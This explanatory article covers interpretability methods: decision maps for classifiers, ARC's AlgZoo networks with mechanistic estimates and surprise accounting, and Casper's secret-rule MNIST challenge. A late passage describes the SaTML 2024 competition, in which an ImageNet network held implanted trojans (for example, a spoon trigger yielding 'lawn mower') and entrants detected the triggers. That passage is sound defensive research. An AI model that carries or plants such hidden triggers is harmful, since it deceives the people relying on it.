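A map tries to stay closer to the data by using a curved surface. It starts with a projection, a method such as UMAP or t-SNE that places each image on the page so that similar images end up near one another. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, give the procedure:

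1. Train the classifier.
2. Construct a projection P and an inverse projection P⁻¹, which turns a position on the page into an image.
3. Project the data to get a scatter plot.
4. Cover the plot with a grid of pixels.
5. Use P⁻¹ to turn each pixel into an image.
6. Classify these images.
7. Colour each pixel by the predicted class.

The second step is the difficult one, because P only defines positions for the images in the dataset. P⁻¹ also has to produce images for the empty space between those positions, where there is nothing to check its output against. DBM trains a neural network on pairs of positions and images to compute P⁻¹. SDBM trains one network to compute both P and P⁻¹. DeepView modifies UMAP so that the positions also depend on the classifier's predictions.

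The basic way to measure error is to project an image, map it back, and compare the result with the original. Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, combined this with an estimate of local dimension. For each image, they took its 120 nearest neighbours and counted the directions that each accounted for at least 1% of the variation among those neighbours. The count averaged 20.0 for the original digits.

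| Method | Mean squared round-trip error on MNIST | Local dimension after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| DBM | 0.037 | 4.7 |
| SDBM | 0.053 | 2.5 |
| DeepView | 0.029 | 7.6 |
| UMAP with iLAMP or RBF | 0 | 20.0 |
| MDS with iMDS | 619,000 | 28.7 |

Neither column is enough by itself. iMDS reaches a high dimension because it returns noise. iLAMP and RBF have no error because their formulas force the surface through every data point, but this error doesn't measure how they behave between those points. To check that, Wang and Telea also measured how far the image moves between neighbouring pixels. The map is unreliable where this distance is large.

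### The surface behind the map

All these methods share a limitation that Wang and Telea (2024) measured in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. A map has two coordinates, so its images should form a two-dimensional surface, although some functions can fill a higher-dimensional space from a lower-dimensional one. Wang and Telea found that the local dimension was exactly 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM. For DeepView it seemed slightly higher near the data, but when they zoomed in, it was about 2 there as well. The lines on a decision map therefore show where this surface cuts the real boundary.

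They showed the problem using three measurements of iris flowers, so that a map's surface and the real boundary could be drawn together. A decision tree had split one species' region into two separate blocks, and only one of three maps, made with DBM, showed both. When Wang and Telea repeated the test in 2025 with six methods and a different projection for DBM, none of the maps showed two blocks. Maps can also make a boundary look more complex than it is. Logistic regression always has a flat boundary between two classes, but DeepView and iLAMP showed it as jagged lines and islands because their surfaces are crumpled and cross the boundary repeatedly. They therefore recommend smoother methods, although a smooth surface passes further from the data.

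Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, draw a map for each stage of training, so that one can watch the regions form. An encoder network projects the data and a decoder maps it back. To place the boundary better, they blend pairs of images from different classes, search for the proportion at which the top two scores nearly tie, and train the encoder on these blends as well. They use four error measures:

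- how many of a point's 15 nearest neighbours are still its nearest neighbours on the map
- the same for its nearest boundary points
- the share of inputs that keep their predicted class after the round trip
- whether points whose neighbours stay the same from one stage to the next also stay in place on the map

The third measure suits the purpose of a decision map better than pixel error does, because a small change to an image can move that image across the boundary. DeepView did badly on this measure, although it had the lowest error of the three learned methods in Wang and Telea's table. The two results are not directly comparable, since DeepVisualInsight maps 512 features from near the end of a ResNet-18 instead of pixels.

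In a ResNet-18, only one linear layer comes after these features, so each class has a single convex region with flat sides in feature space. Any curved boundary in the map, and any class that appears as several separate regions, comes from the projection. The movement of the points can still be informative. When Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs a wrong label, the points for those photographs stayed among their true class for much of the training and moved to the region of the wrong label only near the end.

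Islands on a map can also correspond to differences in the data. *ShapDBM* (2026) maps images by how much each input contributes to the prediction, and its map of a digit classifier had three separate zones for the digit 3. These zones contained light, grey and dark versions of the digit, while the ordinary scatter plot had suggested only two groups. The map suggests that the network's region for 3 is in three pieces but does not prove it, since a gradual change of brightness might connect them. One can test this by changing the brightness of real images.

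A more direct response to the surface problem is to let the user move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) describes an inverse projection that the user can sweep through the data space, so the same scatter plot can produce many different maps. Each map still shows only one surface, but by comparing maps the user can see when a region depends on the surface chosen.

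## Networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that it trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Unlike the image classifiers above, they have few inputs, and their labelling rules are known exactly.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), the post that introduces the collection, examines three recurrent networks that give the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers the one with 10 parameters fully understood and the one with 32 more or less understood. It put substantial effort into understanding the third, which has 432 parameters, but did not succeed. ARC argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

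### The equations

A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time and carries the values of its hidden neurons from each step to the next. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ and d hidden neurons, the networks compute

- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W^hh hₜ + W^hi xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
- logits = W^oh hₙ

W^hi holds the d weights from the input to the neurons, W^hh holds the d × d weights from the neurons to themselves, and W^oh holds the n × d weights from the neurons to the logits. There are no biases, so a network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. That is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. ARC measures accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance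 1).

### The 10-parameter network, piece by piece

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The ideal decision boundary is therefore the diagonal line x₀ = x₁.

The first step is to rescale the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU preserves positive scaling. ARC uses this to turn both input weights into +1 or −1. If we call the neurons u and v, the network then updates them at each step as follows, where x is the number it is reading:

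- u becomes max(0, −au + bv + x)
- v becomes max(0, cu − dv − x)

In the trained network, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. The output weights from u to the first position and from v to the second are positive, and the other two are negative. The logit of the second position minus the logit of the first is therefore Δ = Qv − Pu, for some positive P and Q. The network should make Δ positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is.

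After the first number, u is max(0, x₀) and v is max(0, −x₀), so only one is active. Putting these values into the second step gives six pieces, separated by rays from the origin.

| Sign of x₀ | Range of x₁ | Active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below ax₀ | v | Q(cx₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between ax₀ and cx₀ | both | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| positive | above cx₀ | u | P(ax₀ − x₁) |
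| negative | above dx₀ | u | P(bx₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between bx₀ and dx₀ | both | (Pb + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| negative | below bx₀ | v | Q(dx₀ − x₁) |

The network makes no errors in the four pieces with one active neuron. In the two pieces where only v is active, Δ is positive, and both lie below the diagonal, where x₁ is smaller. In the two where only u is active, Δ is negative, and both lie above the diagonal. This holds for any values of a, b, c and d that are on the right side of 1.

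All the errors occur in the two wedges where both neurons are active, since these contain the diagonal. In the wedge with positive x₀, the decision boundary is the ray x₁ = rx₀, where r = (Pa + Qc)/(P + Q). This weighted average of a and c equals 1 when P(1 − a) = Q(c − 1). If a = 0.6 and c = 1.2, for example, Q must be twice P. The same condition applies in the other wedge, with b and d in place of a and c. Training brought the two coefficients in each wedge to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048) of each other.

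The error rate follows from this. If δ is small, a ray with slope 1 + δ makes an angle of about δ/2 with the diagonal. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of an error is the total angle of the two slivers between the boundary and the diagonal, divided by 2π. This is about δ/2π, or 1 in 13,000 for δ = 1/2,048, which is very close to the rate that ARC measured. If both slopes were 1.1 instead, the network would be wrong about 1.5% of the time.

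The same analysis shows how to build a network that makes no errors. ARC sets a, b, c and d to 1, which closes both wedges, and sets each output weight to +1 or −1. At the end, u is max(0, x₁ − x₀) and v is max(0, x₀ − x₁), and the logits are u − v and v − u.

For the list (3, 1), the first number gives u = 3 and v = 0. The second gives u = max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and v = max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. For (−2, 0.5), the first number gives u = 0 and v = 2, and the second gives u = max(0, 0 + 2 + 0.5) = 2.5 and v = max(0, 0 − 2 − 0.5) = 0. The logits are 2.5 and −2.5, so the network chooses the first position, again correctly.

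### Estimates deduced from the weights

This analysis produced an error rate without running the network on any example. ARC calls such a result a mechanistic estimate and proposes that explaining why a network performs well means producing one. ARC's kind of explanation predicts how often the network agrees with the labelling rule, rather than assigning a class to each input as the explanations discussed so far do. The prediction is checked against the network's actual accuracy.

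"Mechanistic" means that the estimate is derived from the network's structure, not by generalising from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that has n binary inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method with no other information about the structure has no basis for extending that result to the untested inputs, so it must still estimate 0 for them, which gives an overall average of 100/2ⁿ.

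Some mechanistic estimates are poor. For a network that chooses between ten positions, one could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares the squared error of an estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. If a network has accuracy p, the expected squared error from N random lists is p(1 − p)/N. For the 10-parameter network, sampling needs about 13,000 lists to bring the typical error down to 1 in 13,000, whereas the calculation above needs only a few operations.

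The comparison is weak when the quantity is close to 0 or 1. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for a lock that opens on only one combination, guessing a probability of zero gives a tiny squared error and requires no computation. Similarly, guessing that the 10-parameter network is always right is off by only 1 in 13,000, and sampling needs more than 13,000 lists to do better. ARC's remedy for lucky guesses is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then average the squared error over many noisy copies. A constant guess then does badly. Averaging over networks from separate training runs is a better test but takes more computation.

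ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC reasons that a bias too large to be chance must have a cause in the structure. Its example is a circuit with 100 binary inputs that outputs 1 about 49% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten inputs affect the output, a method given that information can get the exact figure by trying all 1,024 combinations of them.

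ARC considers proofs unrealistic for large networks, and an estimate is a weaker requirement. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, even if the interactions are incidental and mostly cancel out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) instead assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. It applies this assumption to a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues had already proved lower bounds on that transformer's accuracy. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but without a guarantee.

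### Counting surprise

ARC's second yardstick, surprise accounting, is meant to tell when an explanation is complete. It adds two quantities, both measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been false. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems given the explanation.

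The 2024 post demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this result carries 256 bits of surprise, as much as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads. Noting that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise remain, for a total of 107 bits.

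The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true. Establishing this requires checking the last gate (1 bit), the placement of NOT gates in 15 pairs of wires (15 bits) and the types of 7 pairs of gates (7 bits). No surprise remains after these checks, so the total is 23 bits. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so any further pattern would be a coincidence.

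For the 10-parameter network, ARC's tally is as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six pieces | 0 |
| Check which coefficient of Δ is larger in each of the 4 pieces with one active neuron | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in both wedges | 22 |
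| Surprise that remains | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Rescaling and deducing the pieces add no bits because they would work for any weights that pass the checks. The match in each wedge adds 11 bits because a coincidence that close would happen roughly once in 2¹¹ attempts. The four bits for comparing coefficients seem unnecessary, because the ratio of the two coefficients in the table of pieces is c, a, b or d, and the second step has already compared each of these with 1. Without those four bits, the total is 36 bits.

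ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, training that finds weights as rare as one random setting in 2⁴⁰ has applied 40 bits. ARC did not measure how many bits training applied to this network, but argues that 40 "plausibly matches" the number, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the wedges almost equal to reach this accuracy. The only firm upper limit it gives is the number of bits in the weights themselves, which would be 320 if each weight takes up 32 bits.

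The result also depends on prior expectations. The circuit's OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. Similarly, the figure of 14 bits for signs and sizes is right only if each check had two equally likely outcomes. A different starting assumption would change both the total and the conclusion that nothing is left to explain.

### Three numbers and approximate symmetries

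Checking every linear region would not count as an explanation of a much deeper network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gains a layer with every number it reads. The surprise of checking all the regions would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, and the check would take more computing time than sampling.

ARC considers even the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and takes three numbers, too deep for checking alone. The network is right on 98.5% of lists. To reduce the work, the researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights, which allow one calculation to cover several pieces. The task has symmetries of this kind too. For example, the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle if all three change sign. A network with exactly this symmetry would need half as many checks. A trained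 network has such symmetries only approximately, and ignoring the differences makes the estimate less accurate.

Jacob Hilton of ARC derived two estimates for this network, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. According to ARC, the estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and the network is more or less fully understood, "although this is less clear" than for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

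That result is good evidence that the researchers understand the task and a way to solve it with these equations, but weaker evidence about the trained network. The trained network gets 1.5% of lists wrong, and the hand-built network gets almost all of those lists right, so it does not describe where the trained one fails.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks reads ten numbers with 16 neurons and is right on 95.3% of lists. Here the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function. After rescaling, they found five that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. With x as the number being read, and with the values from the previous step on the right-hand side, these neurons approximately follow the rules

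- n₂ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄)
- n₄ becomes max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)
- n₆ becomes max(0, n₂ − x)
- n₇ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄ − x)
- n₁ becomes max(0, n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The list 4, 7, 3, 5 shows what they do.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second neuron holds the largest number up to the previous step, and the fourth holds how much the latest number raised it. Their sum is the running maximum (or zero, if no number has been positive). The seventh neuron gives how far the latest number is below this maximum. The sixth does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and the first leaves out the one before that.

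Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because removing a number from a list lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the last row, n₇ is 2, so the number just read, 5, is two below the maximum. But n₁ is 0, so 5 would be the maximum without the 7. So 7 is the largest number and 5 is the second-largest.

ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. Each maximum also includes zero as a candidate, so when at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the second-largest is negative and zero replaces it. This happens for 11 in every 1,024 lists, or 1.1%, which is close to the network's error rate, although the errors may have other causes.

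The hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network cannot contain a copy of the hand-built one. The two must also disagree on at least 3.7% of lists, the difference between their accuracies. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. Most of the eleven remaining neurons are densely connected to one another, and the small errors in the approximate rules grow as the analysis moves to more complex neurons. The five rules above are easy to follow, but they do not yield a useful estimate of the network's accuracy.

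Sampling takes very little computing. One run of this network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so ten thousand random lists take under 30 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. That sample gives the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed the challenge of finding a mechanistic method that is equally accurate for the same amount of computing, and says it would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough.

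### Attempts since

Two readers discussed the 432-parameter network in the comments on the post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that simple formulas predict their values from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. The formulas account for 99.2% of the variation in the data, though only about 95% in some subsets. This reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern and had not yet looked at most of the other neurons.

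The other, Martin Keane, replaced all but the two largest numbers in each list with zeros, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. He also found that ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced the accuracy. In his description, the hidden values follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the position along the spiral into a position in the list. An offset about a quarter as large separates lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

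The next comment in the thread is a request to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded by working out which neurons are active at each step when only two numbers are non-zero. This pattern was fairly stable, so he could multiply the active neurons' weights together to reduce the remaining steps to a single linear formula for each pair of positions. This is the same calculation as the region-by-region formula for the XOR network. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second.

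This explains more of the trained network than the five running-maximum neurons do. But an analysis of lists with two non-zero numbers would predict an accuracy of 100%, because the network makes no errors on them. The errors on ordinary lists come from the other eight numbers, so an analysis would have to include their effect to predict 95.3%.

Gradient-based training cannot directly maximise accuracy on a sample of lists, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the answers. An estimate of this kind, deduced from the weights, can vary smoothly, as the angle between boundary and diagonal does in the 10-parameter network. In a slightly earlier project, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) used such estimates as the training target for a small recurrent network. This often produced higher accuracy than the standard training objective.

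ARC has mostly turned to networks with random weights and hopes to adapt its methods later to each step of training. For wide networks without recurrence, it has methods that beat sampling by tracking averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer, but these break down as depth increases. In mid-2026 ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on them for networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. In the announcement, ARC calls good estimates for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". It also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than non-recurrent ones, because reusing the same weights at every step can create structure that would otherwise be very improbable.

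### Is an estimate an explanation?

ARC's standard has the advantage that a plausible story cannot meet it. The running maxima in the 432-parameter network might pass for an explanation elsewhere, but the demand for a number shows how much they leave out. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, adds the practical argument that someone who does not know why a network works cannot predict which changes in its inputs will make it fail.

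One objection to the standard is that an explanation could meet it by simply stating the answer. If the advice for the 432-parameter network were just the figure 95.3%, the estimate would be very accurate but would explain nothing. ARC noticed this problem in its first version of the matching sampling principle. The revised version requires the same advice to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network, so a single figure is not enough.

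Ruling out such tricks also depends on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no precise definition. Michael Winer of ARC acknowledged this in June 2026 and offered a rule of thumb instead, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He applies it to the parts of a network as well as the whole. Relying on Keane's observed correlations would break this rule, however well they fit the data.

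Even a sound estimate of accuracy gives little information about the decision boundary by itself. In the 10-parameter network, a boundary with slope 1 + 1/2,048 in both wedges and one with slope 1 − 1/2,048 give almost the same error rate, but the errors are on opposite sides of the diagonal. A reader can tell the two cases apart from ARC's derivation, but not from the figure of 1 in 13,000. The table of six pieces is the useful part for someone who wants to know which inputs a network gets wrong.

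The standard also doesn't require that anyone understand the explanation. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be formal objects that an algorithm would use to produce estimates. They may be as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not count as interpretability. Under surprise accounting, even a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

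A reader of the 2024 post raised a different difficulty. Surprise accounting starts from behaviour already known to occur, such as a circuit always outputting "true", but in practice one often wants to find out whether a network ever does something harmful. ARC suggested establishing a weaker claim by sampling, finding the best explanation for it, and seeing what else that explanation implies. For the circuit, the best explanation of "true on at least 99% of inputs" is probably still the 23-bit one, which also proves that the output is "true" on the remaining 1%.

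This requires a way to find the explanation. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

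## A digit classifier trained on a secret rule

ARC trained its networks on rules it had chosen, and then tried to explain the networks. In February 2023, Stephen Casper set a problem in which the solvers would not know the rule either. He gave every MNIST digit one of two labels by a rule that he kept secret, trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 of the labelled images, and published the network. The challenge was to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. (It also included a second network, a transformer that labels pairs of numbers.)

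The rule put about half of the images in each class, and the network labeled 95.58% of the test images correctly. As hints, Casper said the rule could be described in one sentence and provided a picture of a handwritten 1 that he thought might help.

### Why Casper kept the rule secret

Casper was responding to a habit in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. Researchers usually choose both the network and the task, so they tend to pick problems they expect to solve. Casper calls this "streetlight" research, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. Solving such a problem shows that some network can be explained, but gives little idea of how well the same methods would work on a network somebody else picked.

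Knowing the task also makes the network's mechanism much easier to guess. Someone who knows that a network finds the second-largest number can guess that it tracks the largest so far, and then only has to look for the neurons that do this. Casper considers finding the right hypothesis the hard part, and researchers can't skip it when the rule is secret.

The network's errors add another difficulty, because no part of the network computes the rule exactly. Casper thought this was realistic, since networks used in practice rarely learn a tidy rule perfectly.

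### A V-shaped plot

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on the problem at a hackathon. Heimersheim published their solution that May as StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. The network has two convolutional layers, which reduce each image to 400 numbers. These feed a layer of 200 neurons, followed by the two logits. The logit difference is a weighted sum of the 200 neurons plus a constant, so the researchers began with that layer.

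Each image produces 200 activations, which give a point in 200-dimensional space. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points vary most, and plotted the points along the top two. These two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation, and the points formed a V. Images the network put in class 0 were at the corner of the V, and those it put in class 1 were spread along the two arms.

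To find out what the arms stood for, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Many of the pictures showed either a bright 1 or a dark 1 on a bright background. The first group of neurons dominated one arm, and the second group dominated the other. Every neuron that mattered pushed the answer towards class 1, and the network answered class 0 when neither group responded.

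They added Casper's picture of a 1 to the plot, and it was the outermost point of one arm. The outermost digit on the other arm was a 0, which gave them no ideas. They then tried the negative of Casper's picture, made by subtracting each pixel's value from 1, and it matched the direction of the second arm.

The exact formula took some trial and error. Let c be Casper's picture and x the image to classify. The measure that worked best was

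S = Σ x(c − 0.5),

where the sum runs over all 784 pixels. Bright pixels of x raise S where the template c is bright and lower it where c is dark. The proposed rule gives class 0 to images with S between −17,305 and −7,762, and class 1 to all others. This puts about 29,000 images in the middle band, 17,000 above it and 14,000 below it.

S is a linear function of the pixels, so this rule has two parallel flat boundaries in input space, with class 0 between them. With only two pixels and the template (1, 0), S is (x₁ − x₂)/2. The neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) detects the template, and max(0, x₂ − x₁) detects its negative. The hand-built XOR network that uses the difference between its inputs has the same two neurons, and it also outputs class 1 if either is active enough.

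The formula gives the same class as the network for 96.2% of images. "Always class 1" would manage only about half.

### Testing the detectors

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also claimed that 48 of the 200 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful.

They first tested this by setting detectors to zero, expecting that zero would mean "nothing detected". Instead, setting the 31 detectors of the negative to zero moved almost all images into class 1. These neurons have a resting value below zero, so setting them to zero raised them and had the effect of a partial detection. (The published list of layers has a ReLU after the 200 neurons, which would rule out negative outputs, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.)

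Setting each neuron to the lowest value it takes on any image in the dataset solved the problem. For images closer to the negative, switching off the 31 detectors reduced agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while switching off the other 48 had almost no effect. For images closer to the 1, the reverse was true. Agreement would be expected to fall to about 50% if every image in a group fell back to class 0, since roughly half of each group were already in that class.

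They then applied causal scrubbing, with these replacements made all at once:

| Neurons | Image being classified | Source of the replacement activation |
|---|---|---|
| 121 idle neurons | any | any image |
| 48 detectors of the 1 | S above the band | an image with nearly the same S |
| 48 detectors of the 1 | S in or below the band | any image in or below the band |
| 31 detectors of the negative | S below the band | an image with nearly the same S |
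| 31 detectors of the negative | S in or above the band | any image in or above the band |

The network kept 93–94% of its original labels. The figure dropped below 93% only when differences of more than 1% counted as "nearly the same". If we count the 50% expected by chance as zero, 93–94% becomes about 87%, which is close to Redwood Research's two higher scores for its parenthesis classifier. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured performance differently.

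This is strong evidence for the division of labour among the 200 neurons, but the test does not cover the convolutional layers. The explanation describes what the detectors respond to, but not how the earlier layers calculate it from the pixels.

### Why the proposed rule matches the true one

Casper confirmed the solution and later published his rule, which uses distance instead of similarity. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels, Σ|x − c|. Casper assigned images to class 1 if their L1 distance from his picture was small or large, and to class 0 if it was in between.

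The two rules look different but are nearly the same. If x and c are both 0 or 1 at some pixel, then

|x − c| = x + c − 2xc,

which one can check for all four combinations. Adding this up over the image gives

Σ|x − c| = Σc + Σx − 2Σxc = Σc − 2Σx(c − 0.5) = Σc − 2S.

Σc is the same for every image because the template never changes. The distance therefore falls by 2 whenever S rises by 1, so each band of S corresponds to a band of distance from the 1.

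For example, if a picture is three pixels by three pixels and the template is its middle column, then Σc is 3.

| Image | Bright pixels | Of these, on the template | S | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle column (the template) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Middle row | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Ring around the centre | 8 | 2 | −2 | 7 |
| Both outer columns (the negative) | 6 | 0 | −3 | 9 |

If class 0 covers distances from 3 to 6, only the middle row belongs to it. The ring, which looks like a small 0, is in class 1 along with the negative of the template. This is probably why the outermost digit on the second arm of the V was a 0. No handwritten digit looks like the negative of a 1, but a broad 0 has a lot of ink around where the 1 would be and little on it.

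Real MNIST pixels can also be grey. The formula for a single pixel still holds exactly if either x or c is 0 or 1. If both are grey, the true difference is smaller than the formula gives, by

2 · min(x, c) · (1 − max(x, c)).

The correction is at most 0.5 per pixel, when both are exactly halfway between black and white. It is usually small because most pixels in these images are black or nearly white, with grey mainly at the edges of the strokes. It can change the class only of images close to one of the two boundaries.

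The published thresholds mix two pixel scales. With x and c both between 0 and 1, S could never be below −392, which is 784 times −0.5. The thresholds make sense if the pixels of x run from 0 to 255 and those of c from 0 to 1. Dividing the thresholds by 255 gives a band from about −67.9 to −30.4. By the formula above, class 0 then covers L1 distances from about Σc + 61 to Σc + 136.

### How much of the network the rule explains

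Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the 3.8% of images on which their formula and the network disagreed were plausibly the network's errors. The derivation supports this explanation, because a formula that nearly matches the true rule has to disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong.

If the 3.8% disagreement and the network's 4.42% error rate both apply to the same images, the formula matches the true rule on 91.8% to 99.4% of them. The two rules are nearly equivalent, so the figure is probably near the top of that range. At 99.4%, the formula would correctly label 86% of the images that the network gets wrong, and would therefore describe the rule better than it describes the network.

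### What the hint gave away

Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and found the causal scrubbing its most compelling evidence. He had expected the problem to take longer to solve, and several other people who tried the challenges told him they were stuck. But he regretted publishing the picture of the 1, because it allowed one person to find the rule just by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs.

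Anyone can run the network on the MNIST images and collect its labels. Someone who also has the picture might naturally guess that the rule depends on how much an image resembles it, then try a few measures of resemblance to see whether any of them separates the classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn chose their final formula in much the same way, although they also checked how closely each candidate followed the main direction of variation among the 200 neurons.

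The picture was probably not essential to their method. Feature visualisation had already shown them shapes like a 1, and the picture was in the dataset, at the very end of one arm. Casper was confident they would have succeeded without it. Still, the result is better evidence that looking inside a network can reveal its mechanism than that looking inside was necessary to find this rule. The person who studied only inputs and outputs could not have learned that there were two groups of detectors.

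The rule was also unusually convenient because the class depends on a single number, the distance from one picture. Ordinary digit recognition has no such simple rule. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from the AI company Anthropic, researchers say they tried to understand MNIST networks with one hidden layer, could not make sense of the neurons, and eventually switched to language models. They mention superposition as one possible reason for the difficulty. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

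### Later tests with a hidden answer

Some later tests avoid the problem of hints by revealing the task from the start. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are small networks released monthly, with tasks such as counting the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Solvers only have to find the algorithm that the network learned.

Casper thought that reliance on toy problems had made the field unproductive, although a reader of his retrospective defended them as a way to try out immature methods with few resources. His next competition instead used a network that classifies photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The network contained trojans, which are implanted faults that make it give a particular wrong answer when some trigger appears in the image. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for four secret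 triggers. One was a spoon, which made the network answer "lawn mower" about 24% of the time. Contestants knew the wrong answers and could use any method to identify the triggers.

Two of the five entries found all four. One ranked concepts by how much more they affected the faulty network than a clean one. The other trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong answer, and also compared the two networks' predictions. Both needed a clean network for comparison, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model may not have.

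Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much looking inside a model adds to questioning it from outside. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden decision trees, each using one to four of ten listed attributes. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were scored against the model's decisions, not the hidden tree's.

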